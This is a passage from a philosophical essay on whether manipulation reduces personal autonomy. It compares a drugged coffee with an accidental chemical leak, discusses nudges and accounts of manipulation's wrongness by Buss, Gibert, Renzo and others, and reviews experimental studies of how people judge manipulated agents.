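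People may also be better able to protect themselves against a shelf than against a drug. A university might announce that it will promote healthy eating but explain its methods only in a booklet. A student who reads about the shelves may be able to stop them from affecting her at all. If she reads about the spray, she can hold her breath or wear a gas mask, but otherwise she can resist the desire only after it arises. Ivanković makes this claim tentatively and admits that red walls may be hard to ignore even for someone who understands their effect. The experiments in which disclosed nudges worked about as well as undisclosed ones are another reason for caution.

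Finally, a cafeteria has to arrange its food somehow, but it doesn't have to spray drugs. Similarly, a doctor has to wear something. Some chemical choices are also unavoidable, such as the choice of a ventilation system, which affects how much oxygen people get and how well they concentrate, and Ivanković sees nothing objectionable about installing ventilation. He concludes that the three differences together justify the intuition, although none of them does so alone, and he thinks they justify it better for the cafeterias and the doctors than for the diners.

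These may be good reasons to prefer nudges to drugs, but the first two depend on the difference between chemicals and shelves, whether or not anyone planned the influence. A chemical leak also enters the body, and understanding it doesn't stop its effects. Someone who knows how shelf placement affects choices can ignore it just as well if the staff stacked the shelves at random.

The point about unavoidable choices applies to designers, but it doesn't answer their critics. The staff have to put the food somewhere, but they don't have to choose the place for its effect on customers. As Grill points out, designers can choose at random, or base the decision on cost or appearance. Critics who object to the staff's aim are therefore objecting to something the staff could have avoided.

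### Intention and direction

A deliberate arrangement usually differs from the one it replaces in two ways. Someone chose it for its effect, and it pushes people in a different direction. Douglas notes that a nudge would be pointless if it had no chance of changing the direction of influence. But we can separate the two changes to see whether either reduces autonomy.

Douglas describes a customer who weakly but autonomously prefers unhealthy food. Let's add that he is in a hurry and takes whatever is at eye level. There are four possibilities:

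| | Crisps at eye level | Carrots at eye level |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody planned the effect** | He gets the crisps he prefers | He gets carrots |
| **The staff planned the effect** | He gets the crisps he prefers | He gets carrots |

The direction of the push affects whether the customer gets what he wants. Douglas suggests that pushing someone against his autonomous preference might compromise his autonomy. *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond* (Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, 2015) says that almost any nudge will push some people against their preferences, because people want different things. But an accidental arrangement can do the same. It also isn't clear that the customer has more control when he gets the crisps. He would have taken carrots if they had been in the same place, so he got what he preferred by luck. His choice depends on the shelf to the same extent in all four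 cases.

The manager's intention seems to matter little to a customer's control over what he chooses. Imagine that one morning the vegetables end up at eye level because their crates happen to fit there. At noon the manager reads about nudging, realises that this placement leads people to choose more vegetables, and leaves them there so that people will eat better. Customers at one o'clock see the same shelves as customers at eleven and respond in the same way. It would be strange if the earlier customers had more control over what they chose.

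More and more designers are in this manager's position. Grill argues that once designers know about such effects, they must either use them or actively avoid them. The bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby, whom Ivanković quotes, says that with this knowledge "intentionality is forced, in a sense". If intention alone reduced autonomy, a manager could make customers less autonomous just by reading about these effects, without changing anything the customers see.

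Several critics of nudging still think that intention matters. Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018) quotes a 2010 essay by Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who define autonomy as the extent to which people control their own evaluations and deliberation. They admit that if similar weaknesses would have affected someone's choice anyway, deliberately shaping it arguably leaves the action "no less the agent's own", but they say that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". They also admit that a warm smile may help an honest speaker persuade people, but see a huge difference between trying to convince someone with facts and trying to exploit her inattention.

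Douglas quotes two similar arguments. Till Grüne-Yanoff calls nudges manipulative partly because governments use them "with the intention of affecting people's choices". In earlier work, Blumenthal-Barby compared deliberate influence with slavery. She said slavery is so terrible because the slave can't govern himself, and also because someone else governs him in a way he would not endorse.

Grüne-Yanoff's remark can't be the whole explanation. Grill gives the example of a warning sign at a power station, which someone puts up to affect what people do but which wrongs nobody. Blumenthal-Barby's comparison is more useful because it mentions what the slave would endorse. A customer who has been trying to eat better would probably welcome the staff's aim, so on Garnett's account they don't subject her to their will. The customer who prefers crisps might object, and then he is subject to their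 will, though only slightly if the shelf has a small effect. The direction of the influence therefore matters to his independence as well as to what he eats, because it helps determine whether he would reject the staff's aim.

Hausman and Welch's position also makes more sense if ownership and independence are different goods. They allow that the customer's choice may be just as much his own after the staff rearrange the shelves, but insist that the staff have imposed their will on him. These claims are consistent, and only the claim about imposing a will is an objection to designers.

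### A shove on a crowded train

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an analogy to show that deliberate influence can be wrong even when some influence is unavoidable. A man is going to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door as it closes, to make him late. The fact that the rival would have been bumped anyway doesn't excuse pushing him off the train.

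A deliberate act can be wrong even when an accident would have had the same result. Suppose the crowd was about to surge and carry the rival off the train just as forcefully, and the man, not knowing this, pushed him out of the same door half a second earlier. The rival would have ended up on the platform, and just as late, in either case, but the man still did something wrong. A defender of nudging might object that a shove off the train is a different kind of influence from ordinary jostling because it does far more damage, but in this example the surge would have done just as much.

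It doesn't follow that the rival has lost any autonomy. He has lost the freedom to get to his interview on time, but the crowd would have taken that away too. He still wants the job for his own reasons, and he can decide for himself whether to look for a taxi or go home. We could add that he was briefly subject to another man's will, but we don't need that to explain why pushing him off the train was wrong.

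## Is the fault in what the manipulator does, and not in what the target loses?

The man on the train did something wrong, although the crowd would have carried his rival out of the same door. Vera's cousin may be in a similar position. She drugged a relative to get a flat, and nobody at the chemical works did anything like that. Perhaps this is the only reason the coffee seems worse than the leak, and Vera's autonomy is in the same state in both versions.

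Anyone who accepts the no-difference claim should find this diagnosis attractive, because it explains why the claim is hard to believe. People rightly feel that the coffee is worse, but wrongly conclude that Vera must have lost more control over her life because of it. The diagnosis implies that the coffee harms her autonomy no more than the leak does, but it leaves open how much the leak harms it.

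### A condition and a right

This mistake is easy to make because "autonomy" has more than one meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* lists personal autonomy and autonomy as a right under separate headings. Personal autonomy, the subject so far, is a condition of a person. The right is a claim that other people leave certain decisions to her and don't interfere with her body or mind. Illnesses and storms can worsen the condition, but only agents can infringe the right, because only agents have duties.

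Protecting a person's right to make her own decisions can conflict with protecting her ability to run her life. Suppose a patient refuses an operation that would prevent her from losing her memory and judgment. If the surgeon respects her right to refuse, she will gradually lose the ability to run her life. If he operates anyway, he preserves that ability but infringes her right.

When someone says that the cousin violated Vera's autonomy, they may mean that she infringed one of Vera's rights. The cousin did infringe a right, which a leak can't do, but it doesn't follow that Vera governs her life less well after the coffee than after the leak. Similarly, a burglar who takes a family's television infringes a right and a fire that destroys it doesn't, but the family loses a television in both cases.

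Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, does not clearly separate the two meanings. He says that on Kantian grounds manipulation is wrong because it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. Depriving someone of agency changes her condition, whereas insulting her or failing to respect her autonomy is a way of treating her that may leave her condition unchanged.

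### Buss on manipulation and courtship

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duty not to manipulate or deceive one another has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts.

Her first point is that manipulation doesn't take away a person's ability to choose, and usually depends on it. In Shakespeare's play, Iago wants Othello to believe that his wife is unfaithful, so he leaves her handkerchief where it will look like evidence. Othello draws the conclusion himself and decides to kill her. Like Jones quoting Scripture to the voters, Iago depends on his target's reasoning. Buss thinks that if manipulation leaves the choice with the target, it doesn't undermine the target's autonomy. According to the encyclopedia, Todd Long makes a similar argument in his 2014 essay on manipulation by information.

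But being able to choose is not enough for autonomy. Sally chose to kill her neighbour, and she planned it carefully. She seems to lack autonomy because she didn't choose by values of her own. Buss's first point is therefore more convincing about Iago's tricks than about brainwashing or the compound in Vera's coffee.

Defenders of the link between manipulation and autonomy can also question what Buss says about ordinary tricks. The encyclopedia points out that a false belief can stop someone from achieving ends she chose autonomously, which looks like a loss of some form of autonomy. Othello, for example, wanted a faithful wife, but a false belief led him to kill the one he had. The reply is reasonable, but as with the voters who trusted Jones, an accident could have caused the same false belief, and Othello would have been no better off if the handkerchief had ended up in Cassio's room by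 chance.

Buss's second point is that an autonomous person could rationally accept manipulation, so it can't offend against autonomy on the ground that any such person would reject it. She argues that manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and are often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is courtship. A man might wait two days before replying to a message, book the table with the most flattering light, and exaggerate his laughter. His date might leave her glasses at home and pretend to read the menu. Neither would be outraged to learn what the other was doing.

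One reply is that this sort of manipulation is permissible because an autonomous person would agree to it. In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler accept that seduction and deception are sometimes morally fine, but they think autonomy helps explain what is wrong with deception in other cases. They reject Buss's charge that it is a metaphysical error to see an essential conflict between deception and autonomy.

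This reply has some force, but it mostly concerns the right. A patient's consent makes the difference between surgery and assault, and the cut is equally deep in both. Similarly, the man's tactics don't wrong the woman if she would happily accept them, while the compound wrongs Vera because she wouldn't. Neither fact settles how well the two women govern themselves afterwards. (Actually agreeing to an influence can help to make the resulting desire one's own, as it does for a smoker who hires a hypnotist. But the woman in the restaurant hasn't agreed to anything.)

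Buss gives us good reason to doubt that a loss of autonomy is always what makes manipulation wrong. She doesn't show that manipulation never reduces autonomy, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on that. It could still be right if the coffee reduces Vera's autonomy, as long as the leak reduces it equally.

### What did the cousin do wrong?

If the coffee is worse than the leak because of the cousin's conduct, we should be able to say what was wrong with that conduct. Harm doesn't seem to explain it, because the leak harms Vera too, and people object to some manipulation that benefits its target.

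Baron, in *Manipulativeness*, considers the character of the manipulator. She follows Aristotle in treating a virtue as a mean between two extremes. At one extreme is the manipulative person, who goes too far in trying to influence others, or does it in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. At the other is someone who keeps helpful advice to himself or lets a drunk guest drive home. This account explains why we condemn the cousin and not the valve. However, it covers more than manipulation. A man who keeps giving his sister excellent arguments for getting married, after she has asked him to stop, also tries to influence her too much, but he isn't manipulating her. (Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, has a narrower fault in mind, carelessness about whether an influence reveals reasons to its target.)

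The relationship between manipulator and target may matter as well. Patricia Greenspan thinks that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of that relationship. These terms vary, so Vera can expect more candour from a cousin than from someone selling her a car. Greenspan also suggests that autonomy is a less central concern in small-scale personal relationships, although it still limits what people may do. If Greenspan is right, part of what Vera resents is a betrayal. A stranger who gave her the same dose would have changed her mind just as much without betraying her.

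Claudia Mills says a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and will use whichever works. This treats the target as a device to operate, which recalls Kant's idea that we mustn't treat people as mere things. The encyclopedia warns against following Kant too closely. His conception of rational agency is so intellectual that respecting it might seem to rule out any appeal to feeling, even asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what she plans to do. Mills's description also doesn't quite fit the coffee example, because the cousin gave Vera no reasons, good or bad.

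In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use their targets' agency. They deliberately interfere with a target's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does what she has no good reason to do, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Her agency is "turned against itself", and her own thinking serves the manipulator's ends. After the coffee, Vera competently compares rents, reads about winter heating and hires a van, and as a result her cousin gets the flat.

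Renzo has to explain what is wrong with manipulating people for their own good, since the manipulator then seems to serve the target's ends. He answers that the manipulator still imposes on the target the end of achieving her goal, instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. It remains unclear which reasons count. If country life is good for Vera but she would never have wanted it without the compound, it isn't clear whether she has responded badly to her reasons.

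It also isn't clear that Renzo describes a loss. On his view, manipulated people keep their capacity to respond to reasons, and the manipulator exploits it. Vera may therefore think just as well as a neighbour who breathed in the leak, but her thinking benefits her cousin. If she loses anything the neighbour doesn't, it is independence from another person's will, which is also a condition, though only other people can take it away.

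Robert Noggle's 2025 account focuses less on the manipulator's attitude. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. He now says that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and that it is bad because mistakes are bad. Trickery leads people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or excessive guilt. Pressure gets them to act against their better judgment, as when a father gives in to nagging.

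Critics question whether pressure works in this way, and whether the badness of a mistake can explain why people often experience manipulation as a violation. The second doubt is the important one for Vera, because a mistake is just as mistaken when nobody induced it. If wanting to live alone is a mistake, the neighbour has made the same one. If it isn't, because living alone suits Vera, it is hard to say what is wrong with the coffee on Noggle's account.

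### Other rights

Sophie Gibert rejects the starting point of most of these accounts, that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to the target's reasoning. She argues that the wrong is only the infringement of other rights that the target already has (abstract reproduced in Soziopolis, *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*, 2023). *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) quotes her formula that manipulation is wrong if, only if, and because it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by giving her additional reasons, in a way that infringes one or more of her other rights against interference.

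Gibert supports this with cases in which someone makes another person reason worse without seeming to wrong him:

- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the ties seem cheap by comparison.
- A lawyer chooses an expert witness who is charming and a family man.
- A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing safe, and he starts to make risky, bad plays.

Gibert can easily explain the coffee case. Vera has a right that people not put drugs in her drink, and her cousin would have infringed it even if the compound had done nothing. Gibert says we sometimes call rights like this "autonomy rights", but they aren't rights against being prevented from acting autonomously, even if we turn out to have them because we are capable of acting autonomously. This is the distinction between the right and the condition again, so the cousin can infringe Vera's right without making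 her any less autonomous.

Other cases are harder. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Molly seems to wrong Tom, but she hasn't lied to him or touched him. Gibert suggests that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer considers this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have. He also asks why, if Gibert is correct, people so often complain about being manipulated rather than about having their other rights infringed.

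Parmer also doubts Gibert's examples. Many people disapprove of manipulative tactics in courtrooms and negotiations. Even if such tactics are permissible, they might be wrong by default, and the conventions of a competition might remove the objection. Gibert also describes a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, and says nobody owes the man an apology. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is still wrong by default.

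In *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025), Renzo also criticises Gibert's view. His own account of the wrong would explain Tom's complaint without requiring a separate right not to be misled. Molly gets Tom to reason his way to a false conclusion, so that his own thinking keeps him away from Sue and serves Molly's plan. This seems closer to what Tom would be angry about. But if he had read about Sue's previous boyfriends by chance and drawn the same conclusion, he would have missed the same opportunity. Renzo may have identified the wrong better than Gibert, but this doesn't show that Molly reduced Tom's autonomy more than chance would have.

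Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulation needs this sort of explanation. In a 2025 book he argues that it isn't typically bad, and that it seems bad because we think of the worst examples. For example, a host might notice a shy guest and ask him to help with a corkscrew she could manage herself. He relaxes and begins to talk to people. Cohen counts many influences like this as manipulation, and thinks people could hardly get along without them.

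Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, also argues that no single wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. This doesn't quite prove his point, because each case might still have at least one of them. The host is better evidence, since it is hard to find anything wrong with what she does. But kindness doesn't always excuse manipulation. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* accepts that there is generally nothing objectionable about cheering people up, but argues that some attempts to do so are manipulative and even flat-out wrong.

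The dispute depends partly on how broadly we use the word "manipulation". In ordinary speech the word is usually a criticism, and many people would not apply it to the host. If Cohen's broader use is right, calling the cousin manipulative doesn't by itself accuse her of anything. We would have to add that she secretly drugged Vera to get her flat, and that fact is enough to justify criticising her.

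### Four cases

If the manipulator's wrong and the target's loss of autonomy are different things, each should sometimes occur without the other. The table's verdicts on four cases need some explanation.

| | Did anyone act wrongly? | Did the person lose autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| **Vera never drinks the coffee** | Yes | No |
| **Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping her resolution** | Perhaps slightly | Perhaps briefly, but she gains overall |
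| **A mad goddess creates Ernie** | Probably not | No loss of ownership, though he may lack independence |
| **A storm changes Natalie** | No | Yes |

In the first case, the cousin stirs in the compound, but Vera is late for work and leaves without drinking it. The cousin has done something wrong, but Vera has lost no autonomy. The same would be true of Beth and her professor if his brainwashing had failed. Baron can explain this easily, because the cousin's character is the same whether or not Vera drinks. Gibert's formula covers only manipulation that influences someone's reasoning, so she would need to add something about failed attempts.

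The cousin's attempt might be wrong because of the autonomy Vera would have lost, so this case doesn't show that manipulation is wrong for reasons unrelated to the target's loss. Similarly, attempted murder is wrong although nobody dies, but that doesn't show that murder is wrong for reasons unrelated to death.

Manipulation that succeeds without reducing the target's autonomy is better evidence that the fault is in what the manipulator does. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who brings him to the hospital. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. He has manipulated her without changing anything she believes or values. She has lost some freedom because she has fewer options, but her judgment that he should go home is still her own.

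In an example from the encyclopedia, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away, perhaps by making her feel guilty about what returning would do to her sister. Tonya sticks to her decision and is soon running her own life again, so she seems to gain autonomy. Irving may well have been justified, but it would have been better if he had found another way to help. That suggests there was still something wrong with what he did, even if the benefits outweighed it.

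A defender of the autonomy explanation could say that Irving's tactic was regrettable because it reduced Tonya's autonomy for an evening, even though it increased her autonomy in the long run. But suppose that Tonya had instead happened to see a television drama about two sisters, which made her feel equally guilty and kept her at home. If Irving's tactic reduced her autonomy for an evening, so did the drama. Yet only Irving could have spoken to her honestly, so any further complaint against him is about how he treated her. Someone who sees nothing wrong with Irving's tactic can reject this argument, but then has no complaint that a loss of autonomy could explain.

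Mele suggested a version of Ernie's story in which the goddess Diana is "stark raving mad" and so isn't responsible for what she does. De Marco and Cyr mention it as a way to check whether blaming the manipulator affects our reaction to the victim. People can infringe rights without being to blame, as a delirious patient does when he hits a nurse. But it is hard to say which of Ernie's rights Diana infringed, since he didn't exist when she acted. Mary has the best claim to complain, because Diana created the zygote in her body.

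Ernie owns his values as fully as Bernie does. If the diagnosis were complete, any sense that Ernie is worse off should fade once we learn that Diana is mad. If independence matters, that sense should remain, because a mad goddess can still carry out a plan that Ernie would reject. Many people may find that some of it remains, though this would need to be tested by experiment.

Natalie's case is the simplest. Nobody wronged her, but she lost ownership of her values just as Sally did.

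These cases support treating the coffee as a combination of a loss and a wrong. Vera loses what her neighbour loses to the leak, and her cousin also wrongs her, as the cousin would have done even if Vera hadn't drunk the coffee. The wrong is enough to make the coffee worse than the leak, even if Vera loses no more ownership than her neighbour does. This doesn't rule out a loss of independence as well, which Vera suffers only if she drinks.

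### Why disown the desire?

Suppose the police tell Vera what was in her coffee. According to the diagnosis, she has every reason to be furious with her cousin, but no more reason than the neighbour to doubt that her desire is her own. In some cases, people easily separate this kind of anger from this kind of doubt. If a reckless driver puts a man in hospital and he later marries a nurse he met there, he can hate the driver without wondering whether he really loves his wife.

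Many people in Vera's position would want nothing more to do with the cousin, and they might also want to be rid of the longing for a cottage. The cousin's wrong alone doesn't explain why they would want to lose the longing.

Some of it makes sense even if Vera has suffered no special loss. She and the neighbour both still need to test the desire against their old values. Vera also knows that her cousin chose this result because it suited the cousin, which is a reason to check it with extra care. She may refuse to move just to make the plan fail, but she could still regard the desire as hers, like a striker who refuses to work at a job he enjoys.

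In earlier work, Renzo distinguishes manipulating someone's circumstances from manipulating her values and goals. Soldiers who use civilians as shields give the enemy a new reason not to shoot. An enemy soldier who holds his fire has been manipulated, but he has no new value to disown. A child soldier may have a new value to disown if his commanders brainwashed him into thinking that members of some minority lack the moral worth that would protect them from harm. But he should reject that belief wherever it came from, because it is false and monstrous.

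Paul, the father who loves his daughter because scientists made him, is a better test because his new values are good. If he found out what they did, he might want them in prison and still be horrified at the thought of losing that love. Nobody would admire him for giving it up to spite them. So victims of manipulation don't always want to disown the values they were given, and perhaps they shouldn't.

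We can make Vera's case more like his. Suppose she has tested the desire against her old values and found that it suits her. Her cousin has confessed, apologised and gone to prison, and will never get the flat. The neighbour has tested her own desire just as carefully and accepted compensation from the chemical works. If Vera still feels uneasy whenever she looks at the cottage, and the neighbour doesn't, it may be because Vera minds living out a plan her cousin made for her. Or her anger at her cousin may have spread to the desire.

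## Are people's judgments about manipulated agents really about the designer?

If Vera's anger at her cousin can spread to her desire, readers' feelings about a manipulator in a philosopher's story might spread to their judgments about the manipulated agent. Much of the case against designers rests on reactions to Sally and Ernie, and a scheming psychologist is hard to ignore. In 1984 Daniel Dennett complained that discussions of free will are full of "bogeymen" such as nefarious neurosurgeons. According to De Marco and Cyr, Dennett and Bruce Waller both suggest that the manipulator's presence affects our intuitions.

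The presence of a designer could affect people's judgments about a manipulated agent in several ways. Readers might focus on condemning the designer and so judge the agent less harshly. They might imagine that the agent has suffered more damage than the story describes. Or they might think the designer made the agent act, even when the agent's own situation is the same as it would be without a designer. Psychologists and philosophers have tested all three possibilities.

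### A famine with and without a plot

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw gave each of 78 people in the United States one of two stories about a small country in the 1950s. In both, the government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores. People go hungry, and a group of industrial workers raids a border village, stealing food and killing innocent people. In one version the government wants the raid because it is plotting a war, while in the other it destroys the machinery and food by mistake. The workers never learn what the government intended.

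Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the workers should be blamed. The average rating was 4.35 with the plot and 5.32 without it, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations.

In both versions of a second study, with 334 people, the government plotted to get the workers to attack the Shaki village. The workers either did so or attacked the Nobi village on the other side of the country. Blame for the workers averaged 3.89 when they attacked the intended village and 4.27 when they attacked the other one, a difference of only 0.22 standard deviations. Blame for the government was almost the same in both versions, so participants didn't blame the workers less simply because they condemned the government more.

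In a later study with 405 people and four stories, participants also rated how far the third party "made" the person act. Those ratings statistically accounted for about two thirds of the effect on blame, while ratings of how wrongly the third party had acted accounted for almost none of it. A final study of 300 people found that a plot made participants more likely to say that the third party made the person act, but no more likely to say that the situation did, so they don't seem to have imagined a worse famine when there was a plot.

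This kind of analysis can't establish which judgment came first. People may first decide to judge the workers leniently and then say that the government made the workers do it. In the first study to measure both judgments, the evidence for this order narrowly missed statistical significance.

De Marco and Cyr object that the differences in blame are small, which is fair about the two villages but less fair about the first study. Their other objection, which is more important for Vera, is that unlike Sally, the workers don't undergo a sudden reversal of their values. Hunger changes their circumstances, but nobody implants a desire in them.

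### The tourist, the pigeon and the pill

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, used a story closer to Vera's. Cedric is having breakfast outdoors in Manhattan. A tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee, and the drug makes him desperately want to kill someone. He jumps up, knocking over the table and killing Cedric. In the contrasting version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee. The businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, does the same thing.

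They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people and six stories of this kind. They averaged ratings of moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation into one score from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. In three of the experiments, the businessman's score didn't depend significantly on whether a person or an animal dropped the nut, whether the person dropped it on purpose, or whether the person foresaw that the businessman would jump up. The table gives the businessman's average score in the other four experiments, for the versions in which he means to kill Cedric.

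| What happens in the first version | What happens in the second version | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist plans the death and uses the drug | Pigeon drops a nut | 3.52 | 5.74 |
| Tourist drops a nut to fluster the businessman | Tourist drops a nut and only foresees his reaction | 5.47 | 5.83 |
| Tourist plans the death and uses a nut | Tourist wants only to fluster him but foresees the death | 4.87 | 5.44 |
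| Tourist plans the death and uses the drug | Tourist plans the death and uses a nut | 3.63 | 5.42 |

Adding an intention without a drug lowered the score by 0.36 points in one experiment and 0.57 in another. Replacing the nut with the drug lowered it by 1.79, and the score fell below neutral only when the tourist used the drug. For free will alone, the gap was even larger (2.78 with the drug and 5.23 with the nut). Murray and Lombrozo conclude that bypassing is what people find uniquely threatening about manipulation. They suggest that intention has its smaller effects because it strengthens the planner's connection to the outcome and weakens the other person's, an explanation similar to Deery and Nahmias's account of causal sources.

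Deery and Nahmias cite this study and the one about the famine to support their account. De Marco and Cyr reply that the stories about the tourist and the pigeon differ in more than the presence of a planner. The man who drinks the drug was presumably normal beforehand, whereas the man who gets the nut is already someone who would kill to avoid a scald. Participants may excuse the first man because he has changed so much, rather than because somebody planned the change.

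This objection applies to the first row of the table but not to the two middle rows, where nobody takes a drug. It also weakens the evidence about bypassing in the last row, because there too the drugged man has changed more than the man who gets the nut.

The middle rows also have problems. The sixth and seventh experiments both included a version in which the tourist plans the death and uses a nut. That version scored 4.87 in one experiment and 5.42 in the other, a gap about as large as the effect of planning the death. The comparison within each experiment is still fair, because participants were randomly assigned to versions, but an effect of this size needs to be replicated.

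The businessman's intentions also lowered the tourist's scores. A tourist who wanted only to fluster the businessman scored 5.74 if the businessman merely foresaw the death, but 5.13 if the businessman intended it. The businessman can't have controlled the tourist, who had already dropped the nut. Perhaps people hold anyone a little less responsible when somebody else in the story also has a plan, whether or not one controls the other.

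None of the seven experiments includes a pill that falls into the coffee by accident, which would be the closest match to the leak at the chemical works. A nearer match than those experiments is a 2013 study by Adam Feltz, described by Murray and Lombrozo, in which a brain tumour lowered ratings of a person's responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. That suggests people may excuse Sally more readily than Natalie, at least when asked about freedom, responsibility and blame.

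Judgments about a manipulated person also seem to depend on whether everyone else is manipulated. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* found that people judged her less free and responsible when only some people in her universe were manipulated than when everyone was. She is manipulated in both cases, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps from comparing her with people who were not manipulated.

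### What people imagine about Bill

In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Chandra Sripada tested whether people think manipulation damages its victims. All 240 participants read about Bill, who deliberates calmly, kills Mrs White and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. They also read that a Dr Z had planned to take Bill from an orphanage as an infant and script his childhood so that he would kill her as an adult. Half read that Dr Z carried out the plan. The others read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute, and that he came to hate Mrs White by chance.

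Only 36% of those who read about the scripted childhood agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 91% of the others. Participants also said whether Bill had acted on false information, whether his upbringing had kept him ignorant of other ways to act, and whether the killing reflected who he was deep down. Answers to questions like these accounted for 82% of the manipulation's effect on judgments about free will and related matters, and the remaining effect was not significant. Sripada concludes that people think Bill is unfree because they think the manipulation damaged his capacities. He suspects that, if asked why, they would instead mention that another person had caused Bill's desires.

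Another 120 people read the scripted-childhood version with an added paragraph, in which Bill had learned the difference between right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White, and had hopes and dreams like anyone else. This time 66% agreed that he killed her of his own free will. The gap between the scripted-childhood and chance versions fell from 55 percentage points to 25, although nobody read the chance version with the same paragraph added.

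This is good evidence that readers imagine more damage than philosophers intend, but weaker evidence that the designer contributes nothing else. Two of the three questions about Bill's deeper self mention Dr Z. One asks whether Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to", which readers could hardly accept after being told that Dr Z never touched him. In the first study, those two questions, taken separately, accounted for 45% and 33% of the effect, while the third accounted for 17%. So the analysis can't cleanly separate the effect of damage to Bill from the effect of somebody having designed him.

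### Blame, freedom and autonomy

Phillips and Shaw asked about blame, Murray and Lombrozo combined several questions about responsibility, and Sripada asked mainly about free will, control and responsibility. None of them asked whether the manipulated person was running his own life. That matters because someone can deserve less blame without being less autonomous. For example, a starving worker has some excuse for stealing bread, but his desire to eat it is still his own.

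One of Sripada's questions comes close to asking whose desire it was. Participants rated the statement that the killing "does not reflect the kind of person" Bill truly is, on a scale where 7 meant strong disagreement. The average was 6.07 when Bill hated Mrs White by chance and 4.43 when Dr Z had scripted his childhood. Participants were therefore much less sure that the killing reflected who Bill was when he had been manipulated, but on average they didn't deny it. The difference could be due to Bill's strange childhood rather than to the fact that Dr Z planned it.

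In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) asked people about everyday influences on their own choices. In one scenario, with 403 participants, someone swayed their vote for mayor, with or without offering reasons. That person was either a close friend who shared their outlook or an acquaintance whose outlook they didn't know. In another scenario, with 428 participants, an app got them to eat more healthily, either by sending messages that gave reasons or by flashing subliminal pictures of healthy food. The health centre that recommended the app was either one they trusted or one they had never used.

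Participants rated how objectionable, manipulative and welcome the influence would be. They objected less when it gave them reasons, and also when its source shared their outlook. In the eating scenario, they found subliminal pictures from the trusted centre somewhat more welcome than reasons from the unfamiliar one. In a follow-up with 382 people, a shared outlook mattered at least as much as familiarity.

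If only bypassing mattered to people, they should have preferred the reasons from the unfamiliar centre. Their answers fit better with Garnett's idea that another person's will is foreign only if we would repudiate her intention. But Niker, Reiner and Felsen treat these ratings as a measure of whether an influence undermines control, which is doubtful. People can welcome something that reduces their control, such as a sedative before an operation, and object to something that doesn't, such as a rude remark. The scenarios also don't compare designers with impersonal causes, since nobody saw the pictures by chance. Nor do they show whether people mind a machine's influence more than a person's, because the friend and the app influenced different decisions.

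### Does explaining the reaction discredit it?

If people excuse manipulated agents partly because they think the planner made them act, they may be biased, or they may be correctly perceiving something important. Marking students down for untidy handwriting is unfair in a history exam but not in a handwriting test. Similarly, whether people are wrong to take account of a plan depends on whether plans matter, which we can't learn from surveys. If Deery and Nahmias are right, people are noticing a real causal relation.

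There is a clearer reason to distrust people's judgments when they imagine that Bill was damaged. Someone who thinks Bill grew up on lies may be right that such a person would be unfree, but her judgment isn't evidence about the Bill philosophers have in mind. People who assume the worst about Dr Z may still be drawing a sensible conclusion from experience, since a real Dr Z would probably have to lie to a child for years to produce a killer.

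The result about the two villages is harder to defend. The workers are equally hungry in both versions, and an equally ruthless government is trying to use them. It is hard to believe they deserve more blame because they chose a village the government didn't have in mind. Perhaps people blame whoever most needs to be stopped, which would be a practical judgment rather than one about the workers' freedom. But the effect is small, so a defender of manipulator-focused views could dismiss it as a quirk and still rely on the much stronger reaction to Sally.

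The suspicion about villains also can't explain why many people excuse Natalie, since her story has no villain. And a villain's presence might correct a mistake in people's judgments rather than cause one. Pereboom thinks the neuroscientists in his stories draw attention to causes we usually overlook. If he is right, people may take the coffee about as seriously as they should, but not take the leak seriously enough because there is nobody to be angry with.

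### An experiment about Vera

A better experiment would keep the compound, the dose and Vera's later thoughts the same, and give each participant one version of the story:

- The cousin puts the compound in Vera's coffee to make her leave the flat.
- The cousin puts it in another tenant's coffee for the same reason, and Vera drinks it by mistake.
- The cousin spills it into Vera's coffee by accident.
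- The compound leaks from the chemical works.

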